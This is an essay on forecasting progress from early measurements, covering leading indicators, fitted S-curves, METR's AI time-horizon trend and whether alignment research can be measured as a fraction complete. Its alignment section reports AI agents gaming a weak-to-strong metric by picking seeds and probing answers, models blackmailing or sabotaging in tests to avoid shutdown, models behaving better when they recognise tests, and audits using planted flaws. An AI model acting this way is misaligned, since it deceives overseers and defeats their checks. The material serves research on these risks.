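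The 975-step interval also depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, the interval more than doubled. Across 80 models, the alarm went off after 74 to 90 per cent of the time the model took to learn the skill. A new rule based on that proportion was right for all five models in another test. The alarm had not gone off for any of the 80 models halfway to the skill, so the lack of an alarm at that point would not have been evidence of failure.

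Howe concedes that these results are a long way from the largest AI models, since the experiments cover one skill in two-layer models trained on a single graphics card. In published models of up to about a billion parameters, the component also appeared before the skill, but there were too few comparable training runs to test the forecasts. Nobody knows of an equivalent component for most capabilities that worry AI companies. There were no false alarms in 33 blocked models, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 9 per cent.

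### When a hidden measure misleads

A measure chosen because it fitted past results may have fitted them by luck. If a researcher tries 80 useless measures and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. Patel and colleagues had 80 measures to choose from. When they used all the results to choose the best one, its correlation with the models' real ranking was 0.62. When they chose using some tests and checked on others, the correlation fell to 0.54. In separate experiments on grokking, Howe found a measure that seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but it raised false alarms in new runs. It had mostly been detecting a change Howe had made to the training.

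A measure can also rise in cases that fail. In one of Howe's sets of grokking runs, no alarm could keep false alarms below 5 per cent, because the blocked networks showed stronger signs of progress than the successful ones before their jump. Partial credit has the same weakness, because a team can earn it on 49 routine steps even if the 50th is impossible.

A reliable measure can stop working when the methods change. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) covers the opposite end of the scale, where several models answer every question correctly. An AI judge compared their written solutions to predict how they would do on harder questions, and its error was about a fifth that of a forecast based on scores alone. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a new way.

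### The test for a leading indicator

People should test a leading indicator on new cases before relying on it, and should choose the measure and the level that counts as a signal before the test. The indicator passes if it reaches that level well before the score moves in cases that succeed, and seldom reaches it in cases that fail. The failures need to include some that look promising, like the blocked models in Howe's harder language.

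Suppose an indicator rises in 90 per cent of successes. Its likelihood ratio is 9 if it rises in 10 per cent of failures, but about 1.1 if it rises in 80 per cent of them. Many reports of early signals describe only the successes, so readers cannot calculate the ratio.

Failed cases are usually the hardest to get. It takes about 60 of them with no false alarms to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an indicator's false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent. Howe could create failures with little compute by training small models that were bound to fail. But a company training its largest model has only one run, and people judging a research project have to find records of similar projects that failed.

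## How much can a curve fitted to a few early points tell?

Once a score or leading indicator starts to rise, forecasters often fit a curve to the first measurements and extend it to the goal. With several years of data, such a curve can give a fair estimate of the growth rate, but it gives almost no information about where growth will stop, which forecasters have to learn from another source.

### Estimating the growth rate

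If progress doubles at regular intervals, the base-2 logarithm of the completion fraction rises in a straight line, and its slope is the number of doublings a year. An analyst can estimate the slope by linear regression, which finds the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points.

Suppose a team measures its completion fraction once a year, and the best-fitting line rises by one doubling a year. The points typically lie half a doubling above or below the line, so a true 1 per cent would often be measured as 0.7 or 1.4 per cent. The standard error of the slope is s/√Σ(t − t̄)², where s is this scatter and the sum adds the squared distances of the measurement dates from their average. For four yearly points the sum is 5, so the standard error is 0.5/√5, or about 0.22 doublings a year.

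With so few points, the analyst can estimate the scatter only roughly. A 95 per cent interval therefore extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual two, from 0.04 to 1.96 doublings a year. The table shows how quickly the interval narrows with more years of data. The last column shows how many years it would take to go from 1 to 100 per cent, calculated by dividing the 6.64 doublings required by the rate at each end of the interval.

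| Yearly points | Doublings a year (95% interval) | Time from 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.5 to 5.5 | 1.2 years to never |
| 4 | 0.04 to 1.96 | 3.4 to 175 years |
| 5 | 0.50 to 1.50 | 4.4 to 13 years |
| 6 | 0.67 to 1.33 | 5.0 to 9.9 years |
| 8 | 0.81 to 1.19 | 5.6 to 8.2 years |

The best estimate is 6.6 years in every row. After four points, a funder cannot rule out the project taking more than a century, but after eight, the uncertainty is less than three years.

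Measuring more often helps less than measuring for longer. Twelve monthly points span only 11 months and give an interval from −0.1 to 2.1, wider than the interval from four yearly points. Monthly measurements for three years would give an interval as narrow as eight yearly ones, but only if each month's error were independent of the last. Errors often persist, for instance when the same faulty answer key affects every score.

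Records of similar projects can help more. If they had already shown a scatter of half a doubling, the four yearly points would give 0.56 to 1.44 doublings a year, or 4.6 to 12 years.

All these figures depend on the assumption that progress will keep doubling at the same rate until it reaches 100 per cent. The regression is not a test of that assumption, because all its points come from the bottom of the curve.

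### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The usual model of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic equation:

dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L)

Here y is the current level, k the early growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracketed term is almost exactly 1 and the equation reduces to dy/dt = ky, which describes exponential growth whatever the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the turning point, where y is half of L, and then slows.

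Imagine two projects that both start at 0.1 per cent and at first double every year. One will level off at 10 per cent and the other at 100 per cent.

| Year | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.39% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 0.79% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 7 | 5.6% | 11% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 51% |

The second project is 6 per cent ahead of the first after three years and 27 per cent ahead after five. A scatter of half a doubling, or about 41 per cent, would hide both gaps. By year 7 the second project is twice as far along as the first, but the first has already passed its turning point.

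Three perfect measurements would solve this problem if the growth were exactly logistic, because they would determine the whole curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) proves that perfect measurements would not solve it for S-curves in general. The paper replaces the bracket in the equation with a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. The factor it uses, min(1, 2 − 2y/L), stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half of L, then begins to fall.

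Growth under this rule is therefore purely exponential up to half the ceiling. If the two projects in the table followed the rule, their curves would be identical until both reached 5 per cent. An observer could not tell which project would stop at 10 per cent, even from infinitely many perfect measurements below that level.

Few real processes have such a sharp corner, but many have limits that do not affect early growth. The first people to buy a new product may behave differently from the majority, so their purchases give little idea of how many others will follow. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics in which 10 per cent of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. The size of these differences varied between the two epidemics, but their case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. An analyst who assumes a logistic curve because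 it is easy to fit gets what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

### Why fitted curves level off too soon

Software can fit a ceiling and a turning point even to a few early points. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly refitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated in a simulated epidemic. Until the real turning point arrived, the fitted one stayed close to the date of each forecast. Early estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the current level, because a logistic curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling. By this method, a project at 1 per cent would often seem to have a ceiling of about 2 per cent.

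Published forecasts have contained the same error. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later analysts kept forecasting an imminent peak while production rose. A paper from July 2020 predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million coronavirus infections. A little over a year later, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that.

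In his passage on fitting S-curves in the review *Forecasting* (2020), Theodore Modis describes the same bias. He writes that whatever program people use, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. His remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and prefer the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points more weight, though he adds that this needs good justification. Sandberg and colleagues similarly suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth meets resistance early. Both corrections would be misleading if a project really was about to stall.

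Modis and a colleague, Debecker, also tried to measure how uncertain such fits are. They fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data with random noise and tabulated the expected error in each parameter. A forecaster finds the expected error in the tables from the error per data point, the desired confidence level and the fraction of the S-curve that the data cover. Early in a project, nobody knows that fraction, because it depends on the ceiling. If the fitted ceiling is too low, the data will seem to cover more of the curve than they do, and the forecaster will look up too small an error.

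### When the ceiling is known

Forecasting is much easier when independent evidence fixes the ceiling, L. Then ln(y/(L − y)) rises linearly with slope k, so the analyst can again use linear regression and has to estimate only the rate and the starting level.

Suppose a project stands at 1 per cent, is doubling every year and will certainly level off at 100 per cent. A logistic curve takes it to 50 per cent in 6.6 years, 90 per cent in 9.8 years and 99 per cent in 13.3 years. Pure doubling would reach 100 per cent in 6.6 years, so extending an exponential to completion gives almost exactly the date when the logistic curve reaches halfway. The growth rate is also uncertain, and the interval from eight yearly points puts the halfway date anywhere from 5.6 to 8.2 years away.

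Knowing the growth rate helps less than knowing the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points before its turning point, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. Knowing the growth rate moved the average estimate from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.19, so a typical estimate was no closer to the truth. The analysts also made the test easier by assuming beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

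A completion fraction cannot exceed 100 per cent, but growth may stop well before that. A literacy campaign might teach everyone in the towns and never reach the villages. Faulty answers in the original FrontierMath benchmark put a similar hidden limit on scores. Showing that a process can reach 100 per cent takes independent evidence, because the definition of the scale only rules out going higher.

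### METR's time horizon

METR, which evaluates AI models, has produced the best-known curve fitted to early AI progress, and the debate about it involves these same problems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually works several times faster than the person.

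METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate of the time. Each AI model attempts each task several times. METR assumes the chance of success is σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function. The value of h that best fits the results is the model's horizon. This logistic curve describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths, and has nothing to do with whether progress over the years follows an S-curve.

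Unlike a test score, the horizon has no fixed maximum, so it could in principle double for ever. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 107 to 161 days.

The random error in that rate is fairly small, but the choice of tasks and starting year matters as much. The old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period. With the new tasks, counting only from 2024 gives 89 days, while counting from 2019 gives 196. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. That would take 11 months at the 89-day rate, 16 months at the rate given above, and just over two years at the 196-day rate.

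The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

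### A turning point in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a slowdown equally well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its turning point on 6 June 2025. The newest model in their data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, came out in November 2025. Sandberg and colleagues would expect a logistic fit to put the turning point this close to the end of the data whether or not growth was slowing.

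The result also depended on fitting the horizons in units of time, whereas METR fits their logarithms. In METR's original data, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. If a curve predicts twice the actual horizon for both, the squared error in minutes is about 29 for GPT-4 and 30,000 for the newer model. In logarithms, the two errors are equal. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise in nearly a straight line, and very little on the years of growth before 2024.

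Those few models were also poorly measured. As shash42 pointed out in *how to game the metr plot* (2025), the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. METR's intervals usually run from about half the estimate to about double it, such as 2.5 to 10 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Errors that grow in proportion to the horizon are a good reason to use logarithms rather than minutes.

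Ge and colleagues report that their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means a typical miss of 5 minutes rather than 18. But of the curves they compared, they fitted only their own to minimise this error, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. A 5-minute miss is trivial for a model with a three-hour horizon, but it is nearly as long as GPT-4's whole horizon.

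### How the S-curve compared with later models

The S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August, had one of 138 minutes. The curve must therefore have been at nearly two hours at its turning point in early June, which puts its ceiling at a little under four hours.

In December 2025, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, though with an interval from under two hours to over 20. Eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and later estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about six hours, half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

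The 12-hour figure is uncertain. In a note for METR, Alexander Barry tried other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve, which lowered the figure by up to 35 per cent. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. When he also corrected for errors in the human times, most methods gave between 5 and 6 hours, slightly below the adjusted ceiling. Opus 4.6 was therefore strong but not conclusive evidence against the S-curve.

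In November 2025, a forecaster could have worked out how long it would take to tell steady doubling from an S-curve. If the horizon doubled every 131 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's level, it would reach 7.6 hours after six months and 20 hours after a year. On the S-curve, it would still be below four hours at both points. The two forecasts would differ by a factor of two after six months, which is about the usual error in one of METR's measurements, and by a factor of five after a year.

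Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model's abilities and one for the improvement from training it to reason. They estimated that growth on the first curve began to slow in November 2024 and that growth on the second would begin to slow in June 2026. When S-curves are multiplied, new technologies can keep the total growing roughly exponentially as older ones level off. METR's trend then continues only if developers keep finding improvements as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues say no curve can establish that they will. This argument is better than the single S-curve because people can investigate the cause it proposes.

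The two-part model was also harder to test quickly, because its forecasts stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a firm prediction, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

### The choice of shape

METR gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve over time. The first is that it has seen no sign of growth slowing. This reason is weaker than it looks, because an S-curve may show no slowdown until it is close to its turning point. The second is that with data from only the left side of the curve, small changes can produce wildly different ceilings. This reason is sound, and Sandberg and colleagues describe the same problem. The two reasons justify not estimating a ceiling, but they do not show that growth has none.

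Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four curves for the growth of ability to the same data, and all four match the past about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches two horizons, with 95 per cent intervals for the first. Some forecasters use the longer horizon, 125 years, as a threshold for AI that could automate coding.

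| Path | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 |
| Power law, slightly faster than exponential | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

For the exponential path, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The data therefore determine the rate to within about a fifth if growth is exponential, but they barely help to show whether it is. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that including models going back to 2019 would probably favour exponential or slightly faster growth. Moss then added the older models, and the four paths still fitted about equally well.

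### Where the measurements run out

A forecaster who wants to see whether growth is slowing needs accurate measurements of the newest models, but METR's measurements are least accurate for those models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. In early 2026 it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. None was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

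Near that limit, the estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the success curve. Barry changed Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made METR's fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50 per cent at a longer task length, where there were few tasks to correct it. In METR (2026), Kwa admitted having no idea whether the true horizon of the earlier Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and advised readers not to care whether one model was 10 or 20 per cent ahead of another.

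Each doubling of the time a task takes people may not add the same amount of difficulty for AI either, though METR assumes it does. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed all 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI models. They used item-response theory to estimate the relationship from the data, and their version better predicted success on tasks they had held back. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose fairly steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

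Even if models improved steadily, their horizons would rise quickly while they crossed the flat stretch and more slowly afterwards. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to that record might find a turning point caused by the tasks rather than by the models.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their direct estimates of each model's ability instead of its horizon, the points almost coincided with METR's after rescaling. But they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same relationship between length and difficulty, and suggest that difficulty could flatten again or rise more steeply. A forecaster cannot use an exponential fitted to horizons of minutes and hours to determine how hard a month-long task will be for AI.

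### The update of November 2026

METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially. The single S-curve of February 2026 was therefore wrong about these tasks. The two-part model has also forecast poorly so far, although its forecasts diverged from METR's only a few months ago.

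The same update reported much weaker results on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training models on such work is also harder, because a computer cannot easily mark the answers.

Horizons already differ greatly between kinds of checkable work. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. If all three doubled every 131 days, computer use would be about two years behind the other two. For judgement, METR's results do not yet provide a series of points to fit a curve to.

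## Can alignment research be measured as a fraction complete?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, including future systems that may be more capable than people. They can measure parts of this work, such as how often a model misbehaves on a test, but they can't calculate what fraction is complete because, unlike the leaders of the genome project, they have no agreed total.

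### Why there is no agreed total

Researchers disagree about what it would mean to finish alignment research. A minimal definition requires only an AI that can carry out one very advanced task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. A maximal one requires methods that would work on the most intelligent system physically possible. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets a goal between the two. Work that almost meets the minimal definition might be a tiny part of what the maximal one requires.

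*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* argues that nobody will ever finish aligning AI, because both AI systems and the human aims they should follow keep changing. It compares hoping for a final solution to expecting a single paper to bring about permanent marital bliss.

The total may also grow as models improve. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, written when GPT-4 was current, guessed that GPT-4 needed methods at level 2 or 3, which researchers already had, but that its successor might need level 5. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that more capable models have more ways to misbehave, so researchers have more to test for. Suppose researchers have fixed 10 of 100 known failures. If the next models bring 100 new failures and researchers fix 10 of those, they will have fixed 20 of 200, which is still 10 per cent.

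Alignment methods have to be ready before the systems that need them, so AI companies set the deadline. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that models have become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The field can therefore make progress and still fall behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes metrics that could show, among other things, whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety. These metrics would help researchers estimate how fast the deadline is approaching, but not how much alignment work is left.

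### Counting person-years

The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* nevertheless gives a gut estimate that alignment is about 10 per cent done, or perhaps 20 per cent if AI can take over the routine work.

To support this, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares the effort so far with the effort that earlier problems took. It relies on rough estimates from ChatGPT and Claude, whose answers differed considerably. They put the work on AI safety since 2001 at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle figure of 10,000. Making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years. If alignment needs as much, it is between a third and two-thirds done. The Apollo Moon landings, with the rocketry that led up to them, took about 3.5 million person-years. If alignment needs that much, it is 0.3 per cent done.

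The author thinks alignment falls somewhere between steam engines and Apollo, but also compares it to P versus NP, the unsolved question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If alignment is like P versus NP, it needs a new idea, and most of the work so far may not have brought that idea any closer.

The essay also projects the fraction five years ahead. If the field keeps growing by about 20 per cent a year, total effort would multiply by two and a half and the fraction would rise from 10 per cent to 25. With growth of 50 per cent a year, total effort would quadruple and the fraction would reach 40 per cent. Both forecasts assume that every person-year brings the same progress, although the author warns that the last part of a job usually takes much longer than expected. Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty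 gives a bleaker forecast. Multiplying effort by two and a half is 1.3 doublings, and if each doubling has a 5 per cent chance of producing the solution, the chance of success over the five years is less than 7 per cent.

### Supervising a stronger model

Researchers can calculate a fraction for narrower problems, such as how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2023 Burns and colleagues studied a stand-in for this problem, in which a small language model supervises a larger one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their method. They train the small model on correct answers, then train the large model on the small model's answers, including its mistakes. They also train a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find its ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is:

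PGR = (large model's score with weak supervision − small model's score) / (large model's ceiling − small model's score)

If the small model scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 80 per cent and the large model scores 70 per cent with weak supervision, the PGR is 0.5.

The result depends heavily on which models the researchers compare. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports a case where the "weak" model scored 89.4 per cent on an ethics test and the "strong" one scored 86.5 per cent when supervised with correct answers. The formula is meaningless in that case. If the strong model had scored 85 per cent with weak supervision, below both figures, its PGR would have been 1.5.

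Small gaps also make the measure noisy. In one comparison in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4 per cent on 500 mathematics problems and the ceiling was 19.6 per cent. A score in that range has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or about 0.2 in PGR. Large gaps are harder to close. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that its method helped more when the two models were closer in size, but the gap between people and a much smarter AI could be very large.

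Even so, PGR has risen quickly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured PGR on the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

A high PGR did not mean the problem was almost solved. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' other ideas, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not drawn enough information out of the model, and don't think the failure shows a fundamental limit. The agents' best method worked on both mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

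The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. They also changed one answer at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

Even a genuine PGR of 1 would leave the original problem unsolved, because researchers need the correct answers to calculate the ceiling. Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people overseeing a system smarter than themselves cannot reliably know those answers. He thinks the field has not really faced this difficulty yet.

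### Misbehaviour on tests

Researchers can also measure how often a model misbehaves when they tempt it. Anthropic has tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goals or avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's average misbehaviour rate on these tests from 22 per cent. The last column of the table expresses each result as a fraction complete, with a rate of zero as the goal.

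| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour rate | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% | 0% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% | 32% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with ethical reasoning as well | About 30 million tokens | 3% | 86% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% | 95% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% | 95% |

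Training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests closed up to 95 per cent of the gap but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

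Training on the advice data did improve behaviour in other situations. In those examples a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so they are much less like the tests, yet the model trained on them had the best overall result on a broader alignment assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, was also unlike the tests, and it cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

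Two kinds of training therefore produced the same 1 per cent on the tests, and only the broader assessment showed which was better. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they learned from beforehand.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tries to make a fraction of this kind harder to game. Its *closed fraction* is the improvement in a model's score divided by the improvement needed for a perfect score. The paper combines several benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which heavily penalises a method that neglects one of them. Closed fractions of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.34. If any benchmark shows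 no improvement, the combined score is zero.

Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs). For all ten, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Chen and colleagues also had agents train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, after which its alignment scores were close to those of the released model. They warn that this result covers only the ten failures and does not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

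### When a model recognises the test

A misbehaviour rate can fall because models have become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Researchers will measure a rate of 1 per cent.

Small clues can reveal that a scenario is a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research assistant that stores a test for scheming, or secretly pursuing hidden goals, in a file called "scheming_test.py". They add that models can identify who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer would not think to check. Kutasov and colleagues guarded against one form of this problem by using models whose training text was collected before Anthropic published the tests. They still think that Claude treated the scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and acted the part. It misbehaved more when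 the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Companies also use training to fix the failures that tests reveal. If they continue until the tests find nothing, any remaining failures will tend to be ones that the tests miss. In the Windows on Theory post, Barak is fairly optimistic because researchers have not yet seen very significant scheming, so they can use models to monitor other models. But he warns that if models did start to scheme, their alignment would be hard even to measure.

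### Explaining networks and finding planted flaws

Looking inside a model might reveal things that tests of its behaviour miss. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network produces its answers, and they can check an explanation by substituting it for the part of the network it describes. Suppose a network answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, 10 per cent with that part disabled, and 70 per cent with the explanation in its place. The explanation recovers 60 of the 80 percentage points lost, or 75 per cent.

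An explanation of a model can account for a very high percentage of its answers and still leave out the behaviour that matters most. If a model deceives its users in one answer in 10,000, an explanation could cover 99.99 per cent of its answers and miss all the deception.

Audits are a more direct test of whether researchers can find such problems. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who don't know the flaw try to find it. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) describes experiments at Anthropic in which AI agents acted as the auditors. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data seemed to raise the agents' success rate most. Marks proposes that researchers in this area aim to build tools that raise that rate on a standard set of flawed models.

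At the time, only one high-quality model with a planted flaw existed for open-ended audits, and Marks estimates that it took 8 to 12 person-months to build. Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, replied that a method usually either finds a given flaw almost every time or almost never does. If so, an average success rate depends mainly on which flaws researchers choose to plant. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the planted flaws would differ too much from the most dangerous kinds of misalignment, because current models are bad at hiding their aims.

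Researchers know how many flaws there are to find when they have planted them, but not in an ordinary model. An auditor that finds all ten planted flaws could still miss up to 26 per cent of flaws of the same kind, at 95 per cent confidence. Marks therefore suggests also testing auditors on flaws discovered after a model's release, such as the sycophancy in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. This would make the tests more realistic, but they still could not include flaws that nobody has discovered.

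### The dispute over measuring progress

Marks wants a shared measure because alignment researchers, unlike researchers in other areas of AI, often can't tell whether their work is succeeding. He argues that without such a measure, newcomers don't know what to work on, funders can't tell which approaches deserve more money, and a few prominent people decide what counts as progress.

Richard Ngo, replying to Marks, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the most important scientific advances change which questions people ask, so nobody could have chosen a suitable measure beforehand. For example, predicting which problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve would have been about as hard as inventing the theory. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment rather than optimise a proxy somebody else designed.

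Marks agreed that a bad measure is worse than none, but defended his own. He thinks solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. The experiments on weak supervision and blackmail partly support both men. Scores rose without a matching improvement elsewhere, as Ngo would expect, but researchers discovered this by taking a second measurement.

*Safety timelines* suggests judging alignment as a whole by asking 15 experts how likely a proposed solution is to make advanced AI increase human flourishing, assuming nobody interferes maliciously. The solution would pass if their average answer exceeded a threshold such as 85 per cent. But *How difficult is AI Alignment?* points out that there is no consensus on how hard the problem is, and an average can hide that disagreement. If eight experts say 95 per cent and seven say 20 per cent, the average is 60 per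 cent, which none of them believes.

Bowkis and colleagues describe an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI model is not scheming. This estimate is more useful than a completion fraction for deciding whether to release a model, but researchers must combine evidence that may share the same faults to produce it. Suppose three checks each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a scheming model. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1 per cent if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they always miss the same models.

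Some researchers think they don't need to know the total amount of work because they can improve their methods with each new model. On this view, they need to know whether their methods are good enough for the next model, not how far they are from a final solution. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, making this argument. Bowkis and colleagues object that learning from mistakes is unsafe when one overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

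### Which agendas allow a fraction

A completion fraction makes sense for a research agenda when researchers can define in advance what completing it would require. A team could plan to build 50 models with planted flaws, or to close 90 per cent of the gap on ten named benchmarks. It could also state how much progress it expected to make by each date, so that funders could tell whether the team was late.

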